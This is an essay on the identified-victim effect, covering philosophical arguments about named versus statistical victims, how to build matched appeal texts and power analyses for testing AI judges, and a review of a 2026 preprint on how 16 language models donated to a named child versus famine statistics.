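Some philosophers go further and argue that identified people can have a stronger claim to help even when the harm they face is the same, though they don't mean that a name creates the claim. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives the example of Terry Q., who is lying injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner, and adds that we need not know such a victim's name. Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, who edited *Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), similarly define the identified person bias as a greater inclination to help people identified as being at high risk of great harm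 than to help people who face similar harm but whom nobody has identified yet.

Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, distinguishes several ways a victim can be unidentified. We may learn who the victim is only after the decision, or we may never learn because we lack the means. In the strictest sense of "statistical", there is no fact about who the victim is. After a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no fact about which people would have died without it. The psychological experiments that Żuradzki knew of did not separate these cases, so their "statistical victims" may not be statistical in the philosophers' sense.

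In one of his examples, five women are in danger, and without help Alice and one of the other four will die. A rescuer can either save Alice or save the other woman without ever learning which of the four she was. One woman lives and one dies either way, so the question is whether the rescuer has any reason to choose Alice.

A possible reason is that wrongs usually have victims. In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare (2012) points out that I sometimes do wrong by wronging a particular person, as when I ignore your SOS. The rescuer who leaves Alice to die clearly fails her, but when there is no fact about who would benefit, as with the vaccination, it is much less clear who is owed the help. Żuradzki counts Hare among the philosophers who hold that a preference for identified people isn't necessarily irrational or wrong.

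Another defence comes from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the view that an act is permissible only if it is allowed by principles nobody could reasonably reject. People object to a principle as individuals, so many people's small objections can't add up to outweigh one person's large objection. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends an "ex ante" version, in which the strength of each person's objection depends on their prospects before the outcome is known.

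Suppose a clinic can either treat one identified patient who will otherwise certainly die, or remove a 5 in 10,000 risk of death from each of 10,000 other people. Prevention would save five lives on average. But the ex ante view compares people one at a time, and the patient, who faces certain death, has a far stronger objection than anyone who faces a risk of 0.05 per cent. On this view the clinic should treat the patient, even though this means four more deaths on average.

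Philosophers have had much the same argument about HIV in Africa. As Żuradzki recounts, Brock and Wikler favoured spending on prevention because it saves more people than treatment does, and the lives it saves are just as real. In a chapter of a volume edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, Frick replied that there are moral reasons to prioritise people who are already ill, including that they are identified.

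Not all contractualists would give the patient this advantage. Scanlon originally held an "ex post" version, and Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes it as comparing the outcomes that people would foreseeably experience under different principles. On this version, someone who will die has a full-strength objection to losing their life, however small the risk seemed beforehand. If the clinic treats its patient, about five other people will each have an objection as strong as the patient's would have been.

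Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, nevertheless defends some priority for identified people within the ex post version. In Zameska's example, you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person standing in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The chance of killing a person is the same in both cases.

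Zameska argues that you must destroy the box. Contractualism is about justifying what we do to actual people, and the person in front of the revolver certainly exists. If you fire and the box is empty, you have put that person at risk for no one's benefit. Destroying the box is justifiable whether or not someone is inside. If someone is, the two people have equally strong objections and you could spare only one.

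Francis objects that the ex ante view gives implausibly high priority to preventing identified harms over statistical ones. If a thousand clinics followed that priority and made the same choice as the imaginary one, about 4,000 more people would die. Żuradzki reviews several defences, including the ex ante one, and finds none convincing.

But even a successful defence would do little to justify a judge's scoring Rokia above the famine. The three million children in Malawi are actual people already in need, unlike the case of a box that may be empty. On the ex ante view, a child in Malawi who is as likely to starve as Rokia has as strong a claim as she does. And in the sense these philosophers use, an unnamed girl in a particular hospital bed is as identified as a named girl in the next one. Their arguments could justify rating the treatment of a known patient above a vaccination campaign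 that would save as many lives, but not giving extra points for a name. Since the arguments are about whom to help, they also give no reason to rate the patient's death as more severe than any other.

### Whether the numbers add up

A more radical objection is that a larger number of victims doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to help them first. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines having a supply of a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, and five other people need a fifth each. Most people think that, other things being equal, the five should get the drug. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance, and he would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

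Taurek questions the common view that five deaths are worse than one by asking for whom they are worse. In his example, a drug can save either David or five other people. David's death is worse for David, and if the drug belonged to him, he could keep it without wronging anybody. Each of the five would lose a life, but none of them would lose more because four others died too. Taurek would save five valuable objects over one because together they are worth more to him, but he cares about people because of what each of them stands to lose. He thinks pain is similar, since no number of people's minor headaches add up to a migraine for anyone.

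In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) replies that David may keep the drug because giving it up would mean giving up his own life. A stranger who loses nothing either way doesn't have that excuse. Parfit also defends adding up the suffering of different people. Someone might reasonably decide that fifty minor headaches over a lifetime would be worse than one migraine. If fifty people have one such headache each, there is about as much suffering as when one person has all fifty, although no single person feels it all. Parfit also rejects the charge that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

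Some positions fall between the two. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* accepts that numbers matter but allows that the fairness of a coin toss may sometimes matter more, as when choosing between saving 1,000,000 people and saving 1,000,001. Parfit mentions a different compromise for cases where one person faces a much greater harm than each of many others. We might think we should help that person first and still believe that the suffering of the many is the worse outcome.

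Taurek's argument does not support favouring Rokia. He allows himself to save a friend over five strangers, but says that a preference among strangers would be arbitrary without some further reason. The people in the appeals are all strangers to the judge. If it followed Taurek, it would rate the child and the famine equally, which violates proportionality but not monotonicity.

Taurek's view would also be hard to express as a score. On his view, saving one person ties with saving five, and also with saving six, so all three groups would need the same score. But saving six people is clearly better than saving only five of them, because the sixth benefits and nobody loses. A single score for each group can't represent both the ties and this improvement. Taurek limited his argument to choices between entirely separate groups, and admitted that it wasn't obvious how to extend it to overlapping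 ones. *Don't Count on Taurek* develops an argument by Michael Otsuka into a related objection, that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices.

### The correct pattern for each question

The table assumes that nothing changes except the feature in the second column.

| Question for the judge | Feature that varies | Correct pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm to this victim? | Name present or absent | Same rating |
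| How severe is the harm to each victim? | Number of victims | Same rating |
| How severe is the whole emergency? | Number of victims | No fall, and normally a rise until the scale runs out |
| How much money would meet the whole need? | Number of victims, with a fixed cost for each | N times the money for N times the victims |
| How much good would the next $5 do? | Number of victims, when $5 helps one person either way | Same rating |
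| How strong is this victim's claim to help? | Name present or absent | Same rating |
| Which separate group should get help first? | Number of victims | The larger group on most views, a tie for Taurek |
| Who should get help first? | A known person at high risk, or the same expected number of deaths spread over many people | Disputed: a tie for Żuradzki, the known person for Frick |
| How moving is the appeal? | Name present or absent | A higher rating with the name can be correct |
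| How much will donors give? | Name present or absent | The same gap as among real donors |

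## Writing two appeals that differ only in the victim

A matched pair is two texts that differ only in the feature under test. If a judge gives them different scores on average, that feature caused the difference. Rokia's appeal and the famine appeal are not a matched pair, although Small and colleagues used them to compare identified and statistical victims. Raiyan later gave the same texts to language models.

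| Feature | Rokia's appeal | Famine appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Rokia | None |
| Number of victims | One | Several groups of 3 million to 11 million |
| Age | Seven | Children in Malawi, people of any age elsewhere |
| Sex | Girl | Not stated |
| Origin | Mali | Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia |
| Vividness | A child, her family and her community | Figures for harvests and populations |
| Severity | Severe hunger or even starvation | Food shortages, hunger and flight from home |
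| Certainty of the need | A threat | Mostly happening already |
| Effect of a gift | Her life will change for the better | Not stated |
| Length | 85 words | 64 words |

The human donors also saw a photograph of Rokia, but no photograph of the famine victims.

The promise about the gift is probably the most serious of these differences. Rokia's text says that the donation will improve her life, and that Save the Children will help to feed her and provide education and medical care. The famine text lists shortages but does not describe what money would achieve. A judge told to rate how much good a donation would do therefore has a reason unrelated to Rokia's name to score her appeal higher.

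Not every difference favours Rokia. She is threatened with hunger, while most of the famine text describes needs that already exist, so a judge that gives more weight to harm that is certain would favour the famine.

Another problem is that the introduction to the appeals describes donations as relief for the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, but Rokia's text describes the money as going to a girl in Mali, which is in West Africa. A model that detects the contradiction could treat her appeal as less credible.

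In some trials, Raiyan replaced Rokia with one of four other children, boys and girls aged 5 to 9 from Niger, Ethiopia, Zambia and Malawi. This stops the result from depending on one name, sex or country. But all five are young children, while most of the people in the famine text could be any age.

### Confounds in the other texts

In Raiyan's series on the number of victims, only the single child, Amara, has a name. Deleting her name and age would easily fix this, because the comparison would then be between one child in Mali who faces severe hunger and may starve and 100,000 children in the same danger.

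The texts on cultural distance are harder to repair. Those about individuals describe three seven-year-old girls whose lives are in danger, Emily in Appalachia, Katya in Moldova and Rokia in Mali. Those about groups give totals and rates instead. In the Appalachian one, more than 500,000 children lack adequate health care, and an estimated 50,000 have serious, treatable illnesses. Many of the 500,000 may be healthy, so a judge could reasonably rate Emily's condition as worse than theirs. The cultural-distance texts produced the largest average differences in the study, which may be partly because the girls are so ill.

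The three girls also differ in weight, although the preprint describes their profiles as matched on severity. Emily weighs 35 pounds, Katya 30 and Rokia 28. Rokia, the most distant child, is also the thinnest, which could partly hide any tendency to give less to distant victims.

Raiyan's best-matched texts are the two about unnamed patients at a medical centre. One describes one child and the other eight, in almost the same words, with the same illness and the same need for money. The match is worse when Rokia's biography replaces the unnamed child, because the text grows from 43 words to 92 and the new material includes her weight, which is evidence of how ill she is as well as a personal detail.

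### What a reader infers from a name

Removing the visible differences may not be enough, because readers also infer things the text doesn't mention. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example that calling a country "a democracy" changes where people think it is. If people then respond differently, the cause could be the country's political system or its supposed location. Two versions are information equivalent if they leave readers with the same beliefs about everything except the feature under test.

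Names can easily violate this condition. Experiments on discrimination often vary a name to signal race or ethnicity, and *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) points out that researchers typically assume the name signals nothing else. If the name does signal something else, they can't attribute the whole effect to race or ethnicity. In an appeal, "Rokia" suggests a girl and probably a region and a religion, whereas "a child" suggests none of these.

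But a name can carry extra information that readers don't act on. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* used public records to measure what the names in an experiment on politicians could signal about wealth and political resources. It found no evidence that those signals affected whether the politicians answered letters. A language model could respond to the same information differently.

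Researchers can check for this directly, as Small and Loewenstein did for their letters about a family that a charity had already chosen or would choose later. They asked students how needy the family was, and the average answers were nearly identical, 5.7 and 5.6 out of 7. A researcher could ask the model, in separate calls, how old each victim probably is, how ill, and how likely a gift is to help. If the answers change when the name appears, the researcher can fix this by stating the missing fact in both versions.

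### Four texts from one set of facts

A better test starts with the facts and adds the victims' names last. Suppose a seven-year-old girl is in a clinic in Kati, a town in Mali. She has severe malnutrition and will probably die without treatment, which costs $60. The test varies whether the text names the victims and whether there is one victim or eight, so a two-by-two design needs four texts.

| Version | Text |
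|---|---|
| One named girl | A girl aged seven is in a clinic in Kati, Mali, with severe malnutrition. The clinic opens at nine in the morning. Clinic records list her under the name Sira. Without treatment she will probably die. Each $60 given pays for one child's full treatment. |
| One unnamed girl | A girl aged seven is in a clinic in Kati, Mali, with severe malnutrition. The clinic opens at nine in the morning. Clinic records list her under the number 31. Without treatment she will probably die. Each $60 given pays for one child's full treatment. |
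| Eight named girls | Eight girls aged seven are in a clinic in Kati, Mali, with severe malnutrition. Clinic records list them under the names Sira, Awa, Kadia, Oumou, Fanta, Nana, Djeneba and Mariam. Without treatment each will probably die. Each $60 given pays for one child's full treatment. |
| Eight unnamed girls | Eight girls aged seven are in a clinic in Kati, Mali, with severe malnutrition. Clinic records list them under the numbers 31, 32, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37 and 38. Without treatment each will probably die. Each $60 given pays for one child's full treatment. |

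All four texts give the victims' age, sex and location, so the name adds little information about them. The texts describe the same danger to each girl and make the same promise about what $60 will do. Eight names take more words than one, so the texts about a single girl also include a sentence on the clinic's opening hours to keep every text at 45 words.

The girl is called Sira rather than Rokia because a model may have been trained on text about the Rokia experiments and could repeat their published result. The researcher should also rotate the eight names so that each girl is the single victim equally often.

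Listing a child under a number may sound cold, which could lower the score for the unnamed versions. An extra pair of texts without the sentence about records would show whether it does. The named versions are also much less vivid than Rokia's biography, so this design could miss an effect that depends on a life story. The researcher could test vividness separately by describing a named girl and an unnamed one with the same brown eyes, braids and younger brother.

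### The naming effect, the number effect and their interaction

Let N₁ and N₈ be the mean ratings of the texts about one and eight named girls, and U₁ and U₈ the mean ratings of the unnamed versions. The three quantities of interest are:

Naming effect = [(N₁ − U₁) + (N₈ − U₈)] / 2

Number effect = [(N₈ − N₁) + (U₈ − U₁)] / 2

Interaction = (N₁ − U₁) − (N₈ − U₈)

The naming effect is the average change when names replace numbers. The number effect is the average change when eight girls replace one. The interaction measures how much more a name adds for one girl than for eight, so the singularity effect would make it positive.

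The ratings below are invented. Two imaginary judges have scored the severity of the whole emergency from 1 to 10.

| Text | Judge H | Judge J |
|---|---|---|
| One named girl (N₁) | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| One unnamed girl (U₁) | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Eight named girls (N₈) | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Eight unnamed girls (U₈) | 7.0 | 7.0 |

For Judge H, the naming effect is (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.35, the number effect is (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55, and the interaction is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Judge H gives extra points for a name, mostly when there is only one victim. For Judge J, the naming effect and the interaction are both zero, and the number effect is 0.2. Judge J gives the same rating with or without a name and rates the larger emergency as slightly more severe, as it should for this question.

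An experiment with only the usual two texts, one named victim and an unnamed group, couldn't tell these judges apart. Both give 6.8 to the named girl and 7.0 to the eight unnamed girls, a gap of −0.2. The formulas show why:

N₁ − U₈ = naming effect − number effect

For Judge H this is 0.35 − 0.55, and for Judge J it is 0 − 0.2.

The interaction can be misleading when scores are close to the top of the scale. If an appeal for eight unnamed girls already scores 9.8 out of 10, naming them can add at most 0.2 points. A judge that would otherwise add half a point for any name would then appear to show a singularity effect.

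### Control edits

A control edit changes a detail that shouldn't affect the rating, such as moving the clinic's opening time from nine to ten, to measure how much the score moves when the wording changes in an irrelevant way. If adding a name raises scores by 0.35 on average and the new opening time raises them by 0.02, the name probably matters. If the new opening time raises them by 0.3, the test mostly shows that the judge is unstable.

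Trivial edits to a prompt can have large effects on a model's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked several models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, then changed only the marks that separated the instruction from the two cases. About 11 per cent of answers changed for Llama 3.1 70B, the most stable of the four models in this comparison, and about 28 per cent changed for the smaller Llama 3 8B. Both models are now old, and some answers may have changed because the temperature was 0.6. A researcher should therefore also run the unedited text twice to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

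The naming effect should be an average of the score changes with their signs kept. Suppose a control edit raises the score by half a point in some scenarios and lowers it by half a point in equally many others. The average change is zero, so the edit adds noise but no bias. If the researcher ignored the signs, the average would be half a point, and even an edit that only adds noise would appear to have an effect.

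The test also needs an edit that should change the rating. In the texts about Kati, the researcher could replace "severe malnutrition" with "mild malnutrition" and say that each girl will probably recover without treatment. A judge that gives the same severity score after this change is either not responding to the harm or scoring both versions at the limit of its scale. The absence of a naming effect in such a judge is not evidence that it is fair.

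### Choices that can change the answer

Even when the texts are well matched, the way the researcher presents them can change the result. The four texts suit separate evaluation, but in joint evaluation, showing Sira next to the same girl listed as number 31 would give the judge two nearly identical texts, from which it could infer the purpose of the test. It is better to describe two different, equally ill girls, name one of them, and swap which one is named in half of the trials.

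"Joint evaluation" can also mean different tasks. Small and colleagues added the famine statistics to Rokia's letter and asked for one donation. Raiyan had the models divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund and themselves. A pairwise judge has to choose one of two appeals. These tasks could produce different results even if a model weighed the victims the same way in each.

In joint evaluation, the order of the options matters. Raiyan's prompt for dividing the $5 puts Rokia before the general fund, both in the question and in the format for the reply, so a model that tends to give more to the first option would appear to favour her. Running both orders equally often and averaging the results corrects for this. If a judge picks the named girl 80 per cent of the time when she comes first and 50 per cent when she comes second, its average preference for her is 65 per cent, and the 30-point difference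 is due to order.

Oh and Demberg found this kind of error in Takemoto's earlier study of self-driving cars. When they ran its scenario generator, the option that spared the larger group was Case 1 about 75 per cent of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer saving more lives. Llama 2 7B chose partly by label. When Oh and Demberg renamed the cases "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all its valid answers were "(B)", and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed. With balanced scenarios, some of the larger models still showed fairly consistent preferences on several questions, so order and labels don't fully explain the models' answers.

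A scale with more points lets the judge express smaller differences. Suppose a judge able to use decimals would rate the unnamed girl 4.3 and the named girl 4.4. On a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, it may give both girls a 4. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same ratings would be about 83 and 85, although a judge that uses only multiples of ten might again give both the same score. Raiyan's questions about feelings used a scale from 1 to 5 in seven experiments and from 1 to 7 in the other three, so a half-point gap doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

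The wording of the question matters too. Raiyan's first experiment asked for the model's own donation, its advice to someone else, or the amount a typical person should donate. A test of a judge should instead use the instruction the judge will have in practice, and should specify whether to rate the harm to each victim or the whole emergency.

In the other nine experiments, Raiyan told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model could follow that instruction by predicting what a human participant would do, so the result may reflect what it has learned about people rather than how it would score an appeal. The prompts also asked for the donation before the ratings. A model that had just given Rokia $5 might report more sympathy to be consistent with the donation, so ratings used to test a judge should come from a separate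 call.

### The same harm as a need or a wrong

An appeal could say that the girls in Kati are ill because a harvest failed or because a trader sold their families fake milk powder. They are equally ill in both versions, but the second describes wrongdoing as well as need. A judge that gives it a higher score may be rating the trader's guilt, even if it was instructed to rate the severity of the harm.

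The trader should remain unnamed in every version. Small and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt angrier at identified wrongdoers than at statistical ones, and punished them more for that reason. If the text named both Sira and the trader, a higher score could be a response to either name.

A wrong can also change how a model rates the victim. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* found that models' moral ratings of victims generally rose at least as much as humans' did. A judge that rates the girls as more moral because a trader cheated them might also rate them as more deserving of help, although that study didn't test this.

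The models in that study also refused to answer more often when the victim had not consented than in a related version where the victim had given some prior consent. If a judge refuses to rate the most disturbing cases in one version and the researcher drops those refusals, the remaining scores for the two versions cover different cases. The researcher should report refusals for each version and compare only scenarios in which the judge rated both texts.

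The cause of the harm is best treated as a third factor. That means writing all four texts once with the failed harvest and once with the trader, then calculating the naming effect separately for each cause.

### Why the number of scenarios matters most

The four texts about Kati make up one scenario. Running them 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of how the judge responds to Sira, but it wouldn't show whether the judge responds the same way to a flood victim in Bangladesh or a burned child in Peru. The naming effect may be large in one scenario and absent or reversed in another. To say anything about appeals in general, a researcher needs many scenarios, each with its own facts and four texts.

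The simplest case is the effect of a name for one victim, N₁ − U₁. Let δ be the average gap that the researcher wants to be able to detect, and σ the standard deviation of the gap from one scenario to another. The number of scenarios needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ]²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of size δ if it exists. With σ = 0.8 and δ = 0.25,

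n = (2.8 × 0.8 / 0.25)² ≈ 80

This assumes that the researcher runs each text often enough to remove most of the random variation within a scenario. In general, with k runs of each text, the standard error of the average gap is

SE = √[(σ² + τ²/k) / n]

where τ is the standard deviation of the gap between single runs in the same scenario. More runs reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. The table divides 1,000 runs of each version in four ways, with σ = 0.8 and τ = 0.6. The last column is 2.8 times the standard error.

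| Scenarios | Runs of each text | Standard error | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

For the same number of calls to the model, the smallest gap a study can detect is about a third as large with 100 scenarios as with 10. Using more scenarios takes more writing, since each one needs its own carefully matched texts.

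Researchers have made this mistake in other tests of language models. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its coding experiment around 36 tasks, a number not based on any calculation, and then calculated how many times to repeat each task as if every run were independent. But runs of the same task tended to give similar results. With m runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent. This factor is called the design effect. With 13 runs per task, it was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. At 12.4, the 468 runs contain about as much information as 38 independent ones. The paper acknowledges that its statistical power depends on the number of tasks.

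The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, similarly warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. Raiyan avoids part of this problem by treating repeated runs as replicates and the 16 models as the sample. But the 3,726 trials in the first experiment used only five versions of Rokia's appeal and five of the famine appeal. Testing more models helps show how models in general respond to those appeals, but not how they would respond to different ones.

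Matched pairs keep the required number of scenarios manageable. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, comparing two sets of scores on the same items gains power at no extra cost, because

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

Some emergencies are much worse than others, so ratings vary widely between scenarios, but a severe emergency gets a high rating whether or not the victim is named. If ratings of each version have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the two versions' ratings have a correlation of 0.86, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only about 0.8. If the named and unnamed texts came from different scenarios, their ratings would be uncorrelated, and the researcher would need about 565 scenarios for each version instead of 80 shared by both.

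Detecting smaller gaps takes far more scenarios, because halving δ quadruples n. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests of language models, based on a worked example with invented but reasonable values. With σ = 0.8, a test with 1,000 scenarios could detect an average gap of about 0.07 points.

Detecting the interaction takes a larger sample than detecting the naming effect for one victim, because the interaction is the difference between two gaps. If the gaps for one girl and for eight girls each have a standard deviation of 0.8 and vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.13. Detecting an interaction of 0.25 then takes about 160 scenarios. A study large enough to find a naming effect could therefore easily miss a singularity effect of the same size.

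The researcher has to estimate σ from a small pilot before the full test. With 20 scenarios, that estimate is quite uncertain. If the estimate is 0.8 but the true value is 0.93, the test needs about 108 scenarios. The pilot scenarios should also be as varied as those in the full test. Twenty rewordings of Sira's story would probably produce similar gaps, and the researcher would plan for far too few scenarios.

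## What language models gave to named and counted victims

On average, language models donate slightly more to a named child than to famine victims described by statistics, but some models strongly favour the child while others favour the famine victims. These results come from Raiyan's single-author preprint of April 2026, which Raiyan's website still listed as under review in June. No independent replication seems to have appeared yet.

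The models acted as donors with $5 to give, usually in whole dollars. A "donation" here is only a number in a model's reply, since no money changed hands.

### Sixteen models and the original appeals

The first experiment used the two appeals from Small and colleagues, with several variants of each. Over 3,726 trials, the 16 models gave an average of $4.06 to the named child and $3.79 to the famine victims (d = 0.223). An appendix to the preprint lists lower averages for the same experiment, but the named child still received more.

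Human donors in the original study gave $2.83 to the named victim and $1.17 to the counted ones. The models gave more to both, and their gap of 27 cents is about a sixth of the human gap. Raiyan compares the models with Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, which found a d of about 0.10 in people, and concludes that the effect is roughly twice as large in models. If the human effect is close to zero, as the later correction by Maier and others suggests, the difference between models and people is even larger.

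The table shows 13 of the 16 models in order of d. The gap is the donation to the named child minus the donation to the famine.

| Model | Developer | Named child | Famine | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | Meta | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
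| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | $4.32 | $3.61 | $0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | Meta | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | $5.00 | $4.90 | $0.10 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | Undefined |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | Meta | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | Undefined |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
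| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the named child. DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5.2 gave significantly more to the famine victims, although GPT-5.2 did the opposite at temperature 0. The remaining six showed no significant difference.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller tuned Llama gave the $5 maximum every time, which may hide a preference. Leaving these two models out raises the pooled d to 0.265. The maximum may also have reduced the gap between named and counted victims for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger tuned Llama, which gave $5 to every named child.

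Some values of d make a small difference in donations look large. Claude Opus 4.6 has a d of −0.30 from a difference of only five cents, because its answers hardly varied. The base version of Llama 3 70B has a difference of 86 cents but a d of only 0.47, because its answers varied a great deal.

Raiyan suggests that reasoning models, which generate a chain of reasoning before answering, tend to reverse the effect. The two DeepSeek models fit this idea. V3 favours the child, while R1, a reasoning model built from the same base model, favours the famine. But GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 are also reasoning models and gave more to the named child, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

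Most of these models already have successors, and the results give little basis for predicting how the newer ones behave. OpenAI's three models in the study had gaps of $1.60, −$0.15 and −$0.68. The first two, GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, came from the same release.

### Whether training widens the gap

Raiyan argues that the effect is amplified by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. If raters like warm, sympathetic answers, the model could learn to respond more warmly to a child's story. The main evidence is that the effect size (d) was 0.47 for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 1.38 for the instruction-tuned version.

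In dollars, however, the gap was nearly the same, at 86 cents for the base model and 99 cents for the tuned one. Since d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, the standard deviation works out to about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one. If the tuned model's donations had varied as much as the base model's, its d would have been about 0.54. Most of the threefold increase in d therefore comes from the tuned model answering more consistently.

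Training may still have changed the preference. The tuned model gave every named child $5, the most it could give, so its gap might have been much wider than the base model's with a higher limit.

Even a clear difference between the two versions wouldn't show that human feedback caused it. Instruction tuning usually includes training on both example answers and people's preferences between answers, and either could change how a model responds to an appeal. To isolate the effect of preference training, a researcher would need to compare copies of the same model saved just before and just after it.

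The smaller Llama pair can't settle the question either, because its tuned version always gave $5 and its base version often failed to answer in the required format. Raiyan also points to the contrast between the two GPT-OSS models, but both are instruction-tuned, and the most obvious difference between them is size.

### From "a child" to a full story

The original appeals differ in so many ways that the first experiment can't show what the models were responding to. The ninth experiment came closer, by adding details about a single victim in six steps:

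1. A child
2. A 7-year-old child
3. A 7-year-old girl
4. Rokia, a 7-year-old girl
5. Rokia, a 7-year-old girl from Bamako, Mali
6. Rokia's full story, with her appearance, her family and her life before she fell ill

Over 6,148 trials, donations rose by 38 cents when the text gave the child's age, then fell as it added her sex, name and home city. They reached a low of $3.27 at the fifth step and recovered to $3.62 with the full story. The preprint's term for this pattern, "U-shaped", fits only from the second step onwards. Donations should have risen throughout if a name and personal details made models more generous.

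These results show no sign that a name alone makes models give more. The two additions that raised donations, the age and the full story, also added information about the child's need. A seven-year-old may seem more vulnerable than a child of unknown age, as Raiyan acknowledges. The method section gives the first text as "A person in need", and if the models were given that version, the age also revealed that the victim was a child. The full story included Rokia's dangerously low weight.

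The drop in donations when the child was described with only a few bare facts is harder to explain. Raiyan calls it "demographic detail fatigue" and suggests that such facts make the child look like a data point, while a story makes her look like a person. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It also had no control edits, so the drop might be no larger than an irrelevant change in wording would cause.

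### Victims near and far

The gaps were much larger in the tenth experiment, on cultural distance, with effect sizes of 1.26 for Emily in Appalachia, 1.14 for Katya in Moldova and 0.99 for Rokia in Mali.

Emily received $4.08 on average and the Appalachian statistics $2.88, a gap of $1.20. For Mali, the averages were $3.80 and $2.80, a gap of $1.00. These gaps are about four times as large as the one in the first experiment, even though both experiments used the same group of models. The poorly matched texts probably explain much of the increase.

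Distance mattered far less than whether the models were shown a girl or statistics. Emily received 28 cents more than Rokia, while the victims described by statistics received only 8 cents more in Appalachia than in Mali. According to Raiyan, the difference between the girls came largely from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the nearest victims and $2.76 to the farthest. But if all 16 models have equal weight in the average, that $1.77 gap accounts for only about 11 of the 28 cents.

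People showed a stronger national preference in the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, where Americans offered 58 cents more for American children than for Russian ones. It isn't clear what the equivalent preference would be for a model. The prompts never said where the donor lived, so Emily was "near" only if the model assumed that a person paid in dollars was American.

Raiyan takes the small effect of distance as partial support for the idea that training has taught models to treat nationalities equally. Some of the evidence is that the tuned Llama models gave $5 to victims everywhere. But $5 was the maximum, so these donations can't show whether the models would favor some countries over others.

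### One child or eight, again

The eighth experiment separated identification from the number of victims, using texts modelled on Kogut and Ritov's. Across 8,275 trials, it varied whether the text described one sick child or eight, and how much detail the text gave about them. The table leaves out two intermediate levels of detail.

| Text | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No identifying details | $3.33 | $3.13 |
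| Full story for each child | $3.60 | $3.59 |
| Increase from identification | $0.27 | $0.46 |
| d | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Identification raised the models' donations for both a single victim and a group, but slightly more for the group, so the interaction is negative (0.27 − 0.46 = −0.19). The models therefore didn't show the singularity effect that Kogut and Ritov found in people. They also didn't match the later replication by Majumder and colleagues, in which identification made no difference.

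The average therefore gives no sign that the models were reciting the published finding, although some individual models may have done so.

When the texts included full stories, the models gave almost exactly the same amount to one child as to eight. Raiyan calls this "perfect quantity neglect" and concludes that the stories completely overrode the number of victims. Equal donations may be reasonable, though, because the texts don't give the cost of treatment and $5 may do as much good in either case. It is harder to justify giving 20 cents less to eight children without identifying details, because nothing in the text suggests that money would help them less.

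### From one child to three million

Donations fell more when the number of victims rose further. In the seventh experiment, with 2,492 trials, the average donation was $3.29 for one child facing starvation and $2.38, or 28 per cent less, for three million. Other texts described 10, 100, 1,000 and 100,000 children, and donations fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number.

Only the single victim has a name. That would mainly explain a drop in donations between the first text and the second, but donations kept falling after that.

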